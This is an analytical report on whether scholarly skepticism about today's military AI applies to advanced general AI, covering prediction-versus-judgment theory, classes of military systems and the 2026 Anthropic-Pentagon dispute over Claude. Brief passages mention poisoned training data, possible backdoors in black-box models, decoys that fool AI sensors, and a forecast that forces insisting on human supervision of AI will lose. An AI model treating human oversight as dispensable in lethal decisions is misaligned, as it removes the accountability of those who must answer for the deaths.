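# Does Skepticism About Today's Military AI Apply to Advanced General AI?

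## What the skeptics claim and what would have to carry over

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in aerial images, sort intelligence, predict when machines will need repair and guide drones over the last stretch to a target. Many scholars who study these uses conclude that AI has made familiar operations faster and cheaper but left the way states fight roughly as it was. However, *AI At War* (King, 2023) described a widespread belief that the world is on the brink of another military revolution, and *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) found that belief still growing among policymakers and analysts.

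The 2026 American air campaign against Iran has not settled the matter. US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude in the campaign, through a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the campaign clearly showed AI is now central to American warfighting. The former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the campaign brought much faster strikes, but no strategic success and no change in how the United States fights.

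If Steckler is right about Iran, what does that imply about AI far more capable than anything now in service? Even if AI has not transformed war by now, it still could, and present experience may still tell us something about much more powerful systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, discussed both present and future AI in an interview recorded in July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He faulted the national security establishment for "present bias", but also thought it a strategic error to wait for a "messianic" general AI while useful breakthroughs are already at hand. Part of the difficulty is that "AI" covers many kinds of system. *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)*, a paper on military systems, points out that a criticism of one kind will not always apply to another. The skeptics' arguments therefore have to be examined one at a time, and it helps to know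 how the systems work.

### From labelled examples to general AI

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, while machine learning software learns from examples. Suppose an army wants software that finds tanks in drone footage. Engineers collect thousands of pictures, and people mark the tanks in each one. A neural network, which is a program built from layers of simple connected units, takes in a picture as numbers and guesses where the tanks are. Its early guesses are worthless. After each batch, an algorithm measures the error against the human labels and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") to reduce the error. Over many repetitions, the first layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers to combinations of these, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. The result is a narrow machine learning system, meaning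 one trained on examples to do one kind of task.

Training of this sort lowers the error on the pictures in the collection but doesn't guarantee accuracy on other pictures. If most of the tanks in the collection stood on sand in clear light, the network may have learned to rely partly on the sand and the light. Those cues are gone when the same tank is in snow, under netting or behind smoke. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, uses the term out-of-distribution failure for a breakdown on inputs that training did not include. A looser term is brittleness, which means a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those in training. In a well-known demonstration, US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

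The obvious solution is more examples, but a system needs many relevant ones before it performs well, a need called data hunger. Steckler notes that the self-driving car company Waymo has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving, recorded in the places where its cars will run. No army has comparable data for a battlefield it has yet to see. Adding data also doesn't always help. When developers trained autonomous vehicles on records of crashes, the cars learned to swerve so hard that they crashed more.

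This report refers often to two military uses of AI. Perception-and-targeting AI detects, classifies or tracks objects so that someone can attack them. Decision-support software sorts information or proposes options that a person then approves or rejects.

A foundation model learns by the same mechanism from much broader data. Developers train it on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound, then refine it, and the model can then summarize a report, translate it or write computer code with little or no further training for each task. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Developers make an agent by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser, a memory store and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps and act on the result of each. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a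 paper from OpenAI, distinguishes frontier systems that plan, reason and coordinate from narrow uses such as image recognition and late-phase targeting. Pruet and colleagues think the general systems may have the greater potential to transform security. OpenAI sells such systems, so readers may want to discount that expectation, but the distinction holds either way. Pruet and colleagues add that the boundary is blurring as general models take over specialized jobs.

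General AI (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Writers define these terms differently, so two who disagree about how AGI would affect war may just be thinking of different systems.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, reported that general-purpose AI could not complete independent projects lasting several days or do mathematics that needs novel insight. At the end of 2026, frontier models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Frontier models still state falsehoods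 with confidence, and the methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect.

### The position under test

The most developed form of the skeptical view uses a concept from defense planning, the revolution in military affairs (RMA). Michael Vickers and Robert Martinage, quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, define RMAs as periods of discontinuous change that "render obsolete or subordinate existing means of conducting war." Daniels (2022), in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, breaks an RMA into four components, of which technological change is only the first. The others are building the technology into military systems, new ways of operating, and new organizations to carry them out. Assessing the United States and China on each, he found that the technology was advancing fast but unevenly, and that it was brittle and open to manipulation. Progress in military systems that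 used it was "broader than it is deep." He found almost no change in operations or organization, and neither country had restructured its forces around AI. He concluded that AI appeared unlikely to reshape military affairs fundamentally in the near term. His longer paper, *The "AI RMA"*, expects AI to help complete an older revolution, the joining of long-range sensors to precision weapons, before it starts a new one. Others have since reached much the same view. *The Case for Caution* (2025), by the former Pentagon official Morgan Plummer, grants AI revolutionary potential but calls it "not yet revolutionary in practice." In Russia, Kommersant's *Развитие ИИ может способствовать широкому применению ядерного оружия* (2026) describes AI and drones as part of a large transformation of war but denies that they amount to a revolution. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military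 Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. Some who use the same framework disagree. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre calls emerging technologies evolutionary but makes an exception for AI and robotics.

### Three groups of premises

Behind this verdict stand premises of quite different kinds, and writers often list them in one breath.

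Some of the skeptics' claims are about the technology. The most common is that it is brittle. Plummer extends this claim from vision systems, which simple camouflage can defeat, to language models, which "hallucinate", or present false statements as fact. The other standard claim is that AI needs large amounts of data. In Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military*, an older commentary, Tom Stefanick contrasted the armed forces with social media companies, whose users supply captions, hashtags and locations for free. An army has to build special sensors and pay people to label the data, so he expected "a long, slow evolution". Many skeptics add that machines lack judgment, which Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay define as deciding what outcomes are worth, as opposed to predicting what will happen.

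Another premise is that the organizations that would have to use the technology adopt things slowly. Danzig, whom Pruet and colleagues also interviewed, compares the situation to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator program would deliver autonomous systems in the "multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months. According to Steckler, it had delivered hundreds by the deadline in August 2025, most of them a munition that costs roughly $100,000 apiece. Two officials from the program told him that bureaucracy was a main cause, because the money came through the existing services, which insisted on their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Organizations also keep poor databases and work from doctrine that predates the new tools. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the service's data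 was "all over the place" and unlabeled. That year, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces off Yemen, the captain of one warship put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using the system in combat.

Other premises concern war as a contest. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) connects them with the organizational premises, arguing that commercial AI succeeds under favorable institutional conditions that the anarchy of war may not offer. Targeting systems always face an enemy who wants them to fail, which is rare for advertising systems. Russian and Ukrainian troops set out inflatable and plywood decoys, build fake bunkers and wear cloaks that hide body heat from thermal sensors. China is reportedly training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and striking the infrastructure that holds it.

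Production is the other standard example. Ukraine launches about 9,000 drones a day, and software alone can't build them. The United States depends on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in America costs a hundred times as much because the rules keep Chinese components out of weapons. Nuclear weapons belong in this group too, since a state with a second-strike capability, meaning it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack, is hard to render helpless. This affects whether AI could ever give one state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to disarm or coerce its rivals without suffering unacceptable harm.

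### What it takes for a premise to lapse

This sorting provides a test for every argument in the chapters ahead. If the technology changes, premises about the technology no longer hold, but anyone who expects premises about organizations or the contest to fail too must give a separate reason.

The complaint that armies lack data combines three problems, and only the first is a limit of the technology. Present models need many examples, and a model that could learn a new task from a handful of pictures would remove that limit. People who say AI will solve the data problem have usually shown only that it would solve this part. The second problem is organizational, because the Army does not label the data it owns. A better model might do the labelling, but only if someone gives it access to the files, which is also an organizational matter. The third problem is that the enemy hides its equipment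 and plants false signals. A more capable system may detect today's decoys, but the enemy will then have every reason to build better ones.

There are separate reasons, and the most plausible one for organizations is fear. If the United States entered a total war with an equal, Steckler expects that political obstacles would be among the first to fall, procurement rules would loosen along with them, and military culture would give way after some early resistance. Ukraine's experience partly supports him. Before 2022, it took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system there, and it now takes as little as two weeks. Better AI had little to do with that change. Steckler expects some barriers to survive even total war, chiefly the shortage of components that the United States cannot yet make. He thinks technical limits "may evaporate" under sustained research, while many of the other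 bottlenecks are far less open to a technical fix.

Another weakness of organizational premises as general claims about war is that they describe particular organizations. A slow Pentagon delays American use of AI, but it doesn't delay rivals, and it may give an advantage to one that adopts AI faster.

Daniels named in advance the signs that would make him expect a disruption. The technical signs were better computing, learning methods that need less of it, and systems that can explain their outputs well enough for soldiers to trust them. The government signs were dependable testing and new doctrine that incorporates AI. These signs fall into the first two groups of premises. None of them concerns whether an enemy could find a counter, so the premises about the contest would remain unsettled even if every sign appeared.

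When a premise behind their argument no longer holds, skeptics lose one reason for doubt, but enthusiasts still have to make the case for transformation. A record of gradual change doesn't settle what comes next either, because there may be threshold effects, large changes in results that appear only once a capability passes a certain level. Pruet and colleagues leave open two explanations for why AI has not yet altered the foundations of national power. The models may not be capable enough, in which case a new generation could "suddenly unlock" uses that current systems give no sign of. Or institutions may not have learned to use the models they have, like the early factory owners who replaced their central source of mechanical power with electricity and left the rest of the plant unchanged. Better models would change the outcome by themselves if the first explanation is right, but if the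 second is right, they would mostly add to the capability that armies already fail to use.

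## The theoretical case: prediction, judgment and data

Whether a better model could change war by itself depends partly on how much of a decision it can take over. Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, built a theory around this point that other skeptics, including King, have drawn on. Goldfarb had already argued, with the economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, that machine learning lowers the price of prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay applied this idea to armed forces in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) and developed it in a journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

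### Why cheaper prediction might make people more important

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, much like the military's "OODA loop" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Data comes in from the world. Prediction, in the statistical sense, means using available information to fill in missing information, so it includes recognizing a truck in a photograph as well as forecasting where the truck will go. Judgment means assigning a value to each possible outcome, and action means carrying out the choice.

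Lindsay illustrates the gap between prediction and judgment with an umbrella. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet compared with carrying it. Someone who minds a soaking five times as much as carrying the umbrella should take it whenever the chance of rain is above one in five. For someone who minds a soaking only twice as much, the threshold is one in two. More generally, a decision-maker should pick the action *a* with the highest Σ P(*s*) × V(*a*, *s*), where P(*s*) is the probability of each possible state of the world and V(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking that action in that state. Better machine learning improves the estimates of P, but someone still has to supply V.

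When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter to go with it. In the same way, cheaper prediction should raise demand for its complements, which are good data and judgment about how to use the predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay see a precedent in military history. Engines and guns took over much of the action, and sensors and digital networks took over much of the data gathering. Each time, armies needed more human work in other parts of the cycle, and headquarters grew.

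They allow an exception for cases where people can state exactly when a machine should take which action. One human judgment can then cover thousands of cases and the machine can act alone, which gives an organization a reason to concentrate decisions at the top. Where every case has its own details, people have to make a new judgment with each prediction, and people at lower levels make more of the decisions. Medicine has both kinds of case, since some diagnoses point to a single treatment while the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient.

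Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that data and judgment, the two complements of prediction, are both scarce in war. Information from the battlefield is patchy, and the enemy tampers with it. Objectives and rules of engagement depend on political preferences and moral values, and allies and factions disagree about these. A table in their paper gives an example for each combination of the two shortages.

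| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

Supply offices have good records and clear aims, so software can do much of their work alone. A weapon with clear orders to destroy enemy vehicles may fire on its own side if it has poor information about which vehicles are the enemy's. Intelligence staffs collect more than they can read. AI can help them sort it, but people have to guide and audit the work. Strategy and command involve both poor information and hard choices.

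An opponent can also move a problem from one cell to another. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an enemy who faces good machine prediction to try unfamiliar tactics, poison the data or present targets that are more controversial to attack. They therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive.

They limited the scope of their own argument, writing in 2020 that the recent AI boom came from advances in machine learning and not from progress toward automating or surpassing the human mind. Lindsay later extended the theory to language models, arguing that writing text or code is also statistical prediction, but he called general AI "still just science fiction." If drafting an operations plan counts as prediction, however, then so does much of what staff officers do, and less judgment is left for people.

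### Learning from past cases

King attributes the brittleness of these systems to how they learn. Machine learning is inductive, meaning that it generalizes from past cases, and he argues that it finds correlations without recognizing causes or intentions. He sees no obvious data for training a drone swarm to operate in a city where soldiers and civilians mix. He also does not see how an algorithm could weigh political against military factors, as a commander must. He noted in 2023 that even Google and Amazon did not expect to hand their strategic decisions to an algorithm. He keeps to that conclusion in his later book. According to the University of Exeter, he told a panel that AI will not automate war, though it already helps armed forces plan faster and strike more targets.

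King's description of learning from past cases also fits a general model, but his inference from it is weaker for such a model. How far a system can go beyond its training depends on what it learned, and a large share of all human writing contains more patterns that apply to new problems than a collection of tank pictures does. The models that proved the local smoothing conjecture in 2026 had no earlier proof to copy. People also learn from past cases, and Lindsay himself writes that the intuitive side of command judgment develops only through experience of war and the study of history. Learning from past cases therefore doesn't by itself distinguish commanders from machines. They may differ in how reliably they handle unfamiliar cases, but only measurement can establish that.

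Others argue from principle. An article in Military Strategy Magazine presents the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop's argument, which draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but gives fluent replies by following a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. Bishop argues that computers are always in this position, so they will never move knowledge freely between domains and will always be prone to egregious errors. The article stays agnostic and calls this far from a consensus view. Foundation models now work across many domains, which counts against Bishop's first claim. If they do this without understanding, then it doesn't require understanding. His claim about egregious errors has held up better.

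Broad training reduces the need for examples, but it doesn't reveal how many missiles an enemy has hidden in a tunnel. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) lists several obstacles to getting such facts, including collection difficulties, corrupted data, secrecy rules and deception by hostile AI. A more capable model may infer more from the same limited evidence, and an agent that controls a few drones can go and look, but neither can recover a fact that left no trace.

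### A product of peace

Lindsay argues that commercial AI benefits from shared standards, contracts and courts, which keep data consistent and behavior predictable. He calls AI "an economic product of peace." He uses bargaining theory to explain why war suits it badly. War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agreed on who would win, and with what losses, could both do better by settling beforehand. The outbreak of a war is therefore evidence that at least one of them has misread the situation. He expects AI to do best in the parts of military life that resemble peace, such as personnel, medicine and supply, and in domestic repression by well-organized authoritarian states.

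Lindsay tests the argument against eight conditions for tasks that suit machine learning, published in 2017 by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. War looks promising on only one of them, a tolerance for error, and even there hostage rescues and nuclear operations are exceptions. Some of the conditions describe the machine learning of the time. A suitable task had to come with large sets of matched inputs and outputs, and it could not depend on long chains of reasoning or on common sense. General models already work outside those limits, if unevenly. Other conditions describe the task's surroundings. Goals and feedback must be clear, and the problem must not change quickly. Clever enemies will break these conditions however good the model is. Lindsay adds that AI undermines itself when it speeds up war, because it makes the problem change faster.

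He also revives an objection that the computer scientist David Parnas published in 1985, after resigning from a panel that advised on the Reagan administration's missile defense program. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war, and that the enemy might change its missiles on the day of the attack. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and the Navy used to fly programmers to its ships by helicopter to make them. A missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would be too short for people to make such repairs. An agent that could find and fix its own faults within minutes would reduce this problem, but its owners still couldn't rehearse realistically, so they wouldn't know how well it repairs itself under attack until an attack began.

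### Machines with no stake in the outcome

By November 2025, Lindsay was defending a much stronger claim. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, defining AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn." Lindsay argues that language models cannot make moral or institutional commitments to the world people live in, and that they have nothing to lose in a war, whereas people are ready to kill and die. He also argues that no technology can automate the whole decision cycle, because goals and values guide all of it. He adds that AI companies, defense contractors and procurement offices all profit from exaggeration.

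Here Lindsay conflates caring with ability. A chess program is indifferent to chess, yet it beats every grandmaster. Lindsay accepts that machines outperform people at chess and go and will do so at many other specific tasks. To establish that indifference limits ability, he would have to show that some military task requires caring from whoever performs it, not just from whoever orders it. He concedes that he can't do justice to such questions in a short piece. A system that planned better than any general staff while caring about nothing would matter a great deal in a war, even if one counted caring as a cognitive ability and so denied that the system was AGI by his definition. Companies' commercial motive for hype is a good reason to check their claims, but it isn't evidence about what the models can do.

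Stakes matter more when one government is trying to coerce another. Lindsay (2024) points out in *The More Dismal Science* that threats work partly by showing a willingness to suffer. A state may fight with robots because they are effective or because it fears casualties, and its opponent can't tell which. The opponent may then attack civilians to find out. More intelligent robots would not remove this ambiguity, although a state that could disarm its enemy would have less need to persuade it.

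Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, is as confident as Lindsay but reaches the opposite conclusion. He expects AI to exceed human cognition within about a decade, and to disrupt strategic thought and war immediately and totally when it does. Even that AI would face hidden facts and enemies who adapt.

### Judgment that nobody specified in advance

For a narrow system, specifying judgment in advance means writing a rule or a number into the software. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that Agrawal and his co-authors assume this rigidity in their economic model. Machines in that model are at a lasting disadvantage because they have only fixed parameters to go on, so improvements in AI make flexible human judgment more valuable and full automation less likely. That conclusion no longer follows if machines can be flexible too.

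General models can take the kind of loose guidance that officers give their subordinates. A commander might tell a lieutenant to delay the enemy column, keep the hospital supplied and do nothing that would embarrass the allies. The lieutenant then has to work out what to do at each crossroads. A frontier model can often do the same with instructions, a few examples of past decisions and a statement of values. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) calls judgment "the new abundance", since frontier models now rank job applicants, draft diagnoses and write legal briefs at almost no cost per case. However, the paper describes this judgment as "competent-looking", and it expects verification and legitimacy to become scarce. Verification is especially hard in war, because a general who follows a model's advice and wins never learns whether another plan would have lost fewer lives.

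Goldfarb and Lindsay also count as judgment some work that is prediction by their own definition. They write that people must recognize when circumstances have changed so much that the data on hand no longer apply. But whether old data still apply is a question of fact, and a machine could become better than any analyst at answering it without taking over any decisions about values.

Choosing a war's aims means deciding what is worth killing and dying for, which Lindsay calls the pinnacle of judgment. A model might turn part of this judgment into prediction by using a president's speeches and past decisions to predict which risks she would accept. This does not work when leaders disagree or are undecided, because there is no settled preference to predict. Citizens may also think that elected officials should make such choices even if a machine would choose better. So people can keep choosing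 the goals even when AI is better at everything else, but a leader who approves every recommendation has in practice given up that choice. In a review of King's book, Alnajar similarly objects that choosing to defer to a machine is not the same as exercising meaningful oversight.

This gives the skeptics only limited support. A cabinet could set its war aims in an afternoon and leave AI agents to run the campaign for months. Human judgment would still be indispensable, as the theory holds, but most of the officers who now exercise it would have little to do. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves wrote that specifying judgment in advance concentrates decisions at the top. They expected the conditions for this to be rare in war, but general models could make them common.

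### When one system does all four parts

The comparison with bread and butter assumes that butter stays as hard to make as before. If the invention that makes bread cheap also makes butter cheap, dairies gain nothing from it. An agent that gathers and interprets its own data, applies the guidance it has and then acts would supply most of the complements to prediction as well as the prediction itself. The argument that AI must raise the value of human labor would then fail as a general rule, and its defenders would have to name something that stays scarce.

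Goldfarb's later economic work allows for this. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) imagine an island of millions of geniuses who are expert in everything a computer can do and work for modest wages. In a formal model from the same year, *Genius on Demand*, human geniuses at first move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their edge over AI is greatest. In the long run, AI may displace routine workers completely if it approaches the efficiency of human genius. The model is about producing knowledge and includes no enemy, so it bears on the complements argument but not on the whole case about war.

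The ability to check AI's work may remain scarce. One person can assess one agent's output, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* observes, but will not have time to assess the output of a hundred agents working at once. Armies under pressure may respond by checking less. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any force that insists on human supervision will lose. The article also says that strategists will then need the deepest understanding of war they can get. If that is right, human judgment would matter most before the fighting, when people prepare the systems.

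### Whether to strike a bridge

Suppose an enemy brigade brings its supplies over a bridge that townspeople also use to reach their hospital. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no formula fixes what counts as excessive. The steps in deciding whether to attack the bridge fit into Goldfarb and Lindsay's table roughly as follows.

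| Step | With a narrow classifier | With a capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find the military trucks | Automation advantage in familiar images; automation risk if the enemy switches to civilian trucks | Automation advantage more often, because the agent can compare sources and ask for another look |
| Work out when civilians cross | Human-machine teaming | Near automation advantage, if the footage is good |
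| Estimate how long the brigade would be delayed | Automation risk, so engineers do it | Still automation risk, if the enemy may have a hidden crossing |
| Weigh the delay against the lives | Human advantage | Automation risk where guidance settles the trade-off; human advantage where it does not |

The classifier only finds trucks. Officers study the footage, engineers estimate the delay, and a commander decides. The agent could do most of that work and might also suggest an option nobody had asked about, such as hitting the approach road at three in the morning instead of the bridge.

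The agent does not fully automate the last step. Good guidance moves a case up the table, from difficult judgment to defined judgment, but only better information moves it left, from sparse data to plentiful data. If the agent knows exactly how its commander values lives and time but is wrong about the hidden crossing, it will destroy the bridge for nothing. Goldfarb and Lindsay call this error automation risk.

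Guidance also does not cover every situation. Suppose that destroying the bridge would save a surrounded battalion but kill about forty townspeople, and that the orders do not rank saving the battalion against sparing the townspeople. The agent can predict the defense minister's decision, but she has not made it, and she is the one who must answer for the deaths.

If enemy commanders learn that the agent spares the bridge when civilians are on it, they can send their trucks across while parents are taking children to school. A very capable agent might foresee this and find another way to stop the supplies. If there is no other way, the minister faces the same choice as before, with more civilians on the bridge.

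## Which systems the debate is talking about

People use "AI" for both the classifier and the agent at the bridge, though the two differ in nearly everything that matters to a commander. The term also covers software that merges radar and camera reports into one map, a program that steers a drone over its last few hundred meters, a chatbot that drafts a staff officer's emails, and AGI, which nobody has built. A finding about one of these systems applies to another only if both share whatever caused the result. If a tank classifier fails in snow because its training pictures showed only sand, that is no reason to expect a language model to write a bad supply plan. Nor does a language model's success in mathematics suggest that it can spot a tank in a snowstorm.

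### What armies use

Nathan Gabriel Wood and six colleagues, most of them at the Hamburg University of Technology, develop this complaint in *Stop Saying "AI"*, released as a preprint in February 2026 and published in a philosophy journal in May. They sort military systems by function and describe what can go wrong with each. They call the list loose and incomplete, partly because armies keep many details secret.

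| Job | Examples | Limits that Wood and colleagues stress |
|---|---|---|
| Processing intelligence | Palantir's MetaConstellation, Clearview AI's face recognition, Primer's speech analysis | False matches, misread dialects, users who trust the output too readily |
| Nominating targets | Israel's Lavender and Gospel | Biased data, false positives, officers who hand over the decision to kill |
| Guidance over the last stretch | South Korea's Cheongeom missile, add-on modules for Ukrainian drones | Brittleness, too little training |
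| Flying whole missions | Helsing's Centaur, which has flown a Gripen fighter in a test | Overloaded human commanders, pressure to cut them out because they are slow |
| Swarms | Mostly still in development | Lost links between drones, behavior that people cannot follow |
| Maintenance and refueling | The US Air Force's PANDA, Airbus's Auto'Mate | Gaps in the records, wartime changes that the software has not seen |
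| Devising tactics | The American Gamebreaker and German Ghostplay projects | Strategies that nobody can explain or predict |
| Paperwork | GAMECHANGER, Ask Sage, iFinder | Invented statements, altered legal terms, poisoned training data |

Some of these limits are specific to one job. Maintenance software predicts breakdowns from records of earlier ones, but a crash may destroy the aircraft's records, so the software has the least data on the worst failures. In a war of attrition, commanders may want only minimal repairs on aircraft they expect to lose soon, and software trained on peacetime practice may not adjust.

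The developers of the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile, trained it on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues convert this into between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that it is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles with people inside. But running time is a poor measure, because neighboring frames of a film are almost identical, while a well-chosen set of stills can be very varied. It matters more whether the images cover the conditions the missile will meet.

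Some familiar criticisms apply to some classes of system but not others. The worry that people will hand over the decision to kill applies to Lavender, which scores people as possible threats using phone records, social media connections and changes of address, because an officer can approve its suggestions without much thought. It applies less to a homing missile, since a person has already decided where to send it and what it may attack. The main worry with the missile is whether it hits the right target. Bias against certain faces is a problem for Clearview's system but hardly for Primer's, which works on intercepted speech and might instead flag a harmless local expression. Fabrication is a serious risk when a language model writes a report. It is much less of a risk for GAMECHANGER, a language-model tool that Pentagon staff use to search their own regulations, because it mostly finds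 documents instead of writing them.

Wood and colleagues do not always follow their own advice. They open their discussion of target nomination by remarking on "how brittle AI systems can be", citing an article from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They also hold that no machine's output can count as a judgment, which is a claim about every class of system. In the preprint they wrote that "at no point" should anyone discuss AI as such, but in the journal version they softened this to "in general" and accepted that laws may need a broad term.

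A skeptic could also find support in their summary table, which lists either reliability or robustness (steady performance when conditions change) among the technical challenges for all eleven capabilities it covers. But the failures grouped under those terms have different causes, so it can mislead to describe them as one weakness of "AI". A missile that mistakes a bus for a tank needs better pictures or another sensor. Maintenance software that has no data on crashes needs records that may not exist. A chatbot that replaces a legal term with a near-synonym needs someone, or another program, to compare its text with the original. Engineers could solve any one of these problems without solving the other two.

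### Two ways to overreach

An undated Hoover Institution essay distinguishes the techniques behind military AI more carefully than most writing on the subject, but it still overreaches in both directions. Its author explains machine learning with software that learns to tell a dog from a cat, then treats AI "of any currently fielded variety" as a probabilistic tool that is more likely to be wrong the further its input is from the training data. The author gives this as the reason people still pilot the drones in Ukraine.

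Learned systems do tend to get worse on unfamiliar input, but how much worse depends partly on the breadth of their training. The essay also contrasts AI with ordinary software, which gives the same output for the same input. Language models often vary their answers because they usually pick each word by sampling from a list of likely ones, but a trained image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time. The essay treats poor performance on unfamiliar input and inconsistent output as weaknesses of all AI, though it has drawn them from different classes of system.

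The same essay opens with the enthusiastic version. Armies in Ukraine and Gaza use AI to find targets, fly drones and support tactical decisions, and the author concludes from this that "machines are beginning to automate human reasoning." Software that labels trucks in a video saves an analyst hours, but it does not plan a campaign. A drone that homes in on a tank after losing its radio link shows that a small computer can do one visual task well. The essay does not extend its conclusion to superintelligence, which would be a much longer step. Anyone who expects superintelligence to transform war needs a different kind of evidence, about what general models can do and how fast they are improving.

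Official forecasts can be just as vague about which systems they mean. In a January 2026 strategy, the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, predicted that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade." According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the strategy's seven leading projects include both Swarm Forge and GenAI.mil, a platform for generative AI. The forecast would count as correct if drone swarms changed how armies fight while chatbots only saved clerks some time, or if chatbots made the larger difference.

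Classifiers that did well in the laboratory have failed outside it, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions of when AGI will arrive. But these failures don't suggest that AGI would matter little in war if someone built it. A system that matched people at most mental work would, by definition, be about as good as a person at noticing that something in a picture looks wrong.

### One model in three roles

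In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing its use on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

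The argument that followed mixed together Claude's roles as an office tool, an aid to targeting and a possible autonomous weapon. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government in March, mentions document review and the rapid processing of complex data. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Pirate Wires (2026) that the contract he inherited barred him from using Claude to plan strikes. He also described a drone swarm attacking a sleeping base, where a laser would have to fire without waiting for a person, and a hypersonic missile attack that left 90 seconds to respond. Outsiders could not easily tell which of these roles Claude had. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted that the Pentagon had not published the full range of uses for the companies'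 models.

Anthropic based its objection to autonomous weapons mainly on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He limited this judgment to present systems. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital, thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense, and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. In its complaint, Anthropic added that it had not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the model can confidently state falsehoods and give different answers to the same prompt.

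This is useful evidence, because a company rarely tells a large customer that its product is unfit for a purpose. But it comes from an interested party, since Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer and was building a legal case. The evidence is also limited to models from a particular time. The newest ones named in the complaint came out in February 2026, and Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, in April. The lack of testing shows that nobody at Anthropic could say how often a model would fail, but it doesn't show that the model would fail.

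Pentagon officials used the word "reliable" mostly about the supplier. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported that Michael asked on a podcast for a "reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle." He told Fortune (2026) that he feared an outage or a refusal by the software during a fight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an undisputed account in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Three days after the meeting, he announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

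Michael did raise a technical worry in the memo that justified the designation. He warned of "drift", in which Claude might "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic, and of a "black box" with hidden biases or backdoors. Such drift can affect a system that its developers keep retraining while people use it. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. A fixed model can still become outdated as the world changes, but that is a different problem and involves no sabotage. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and rested its case on trust.

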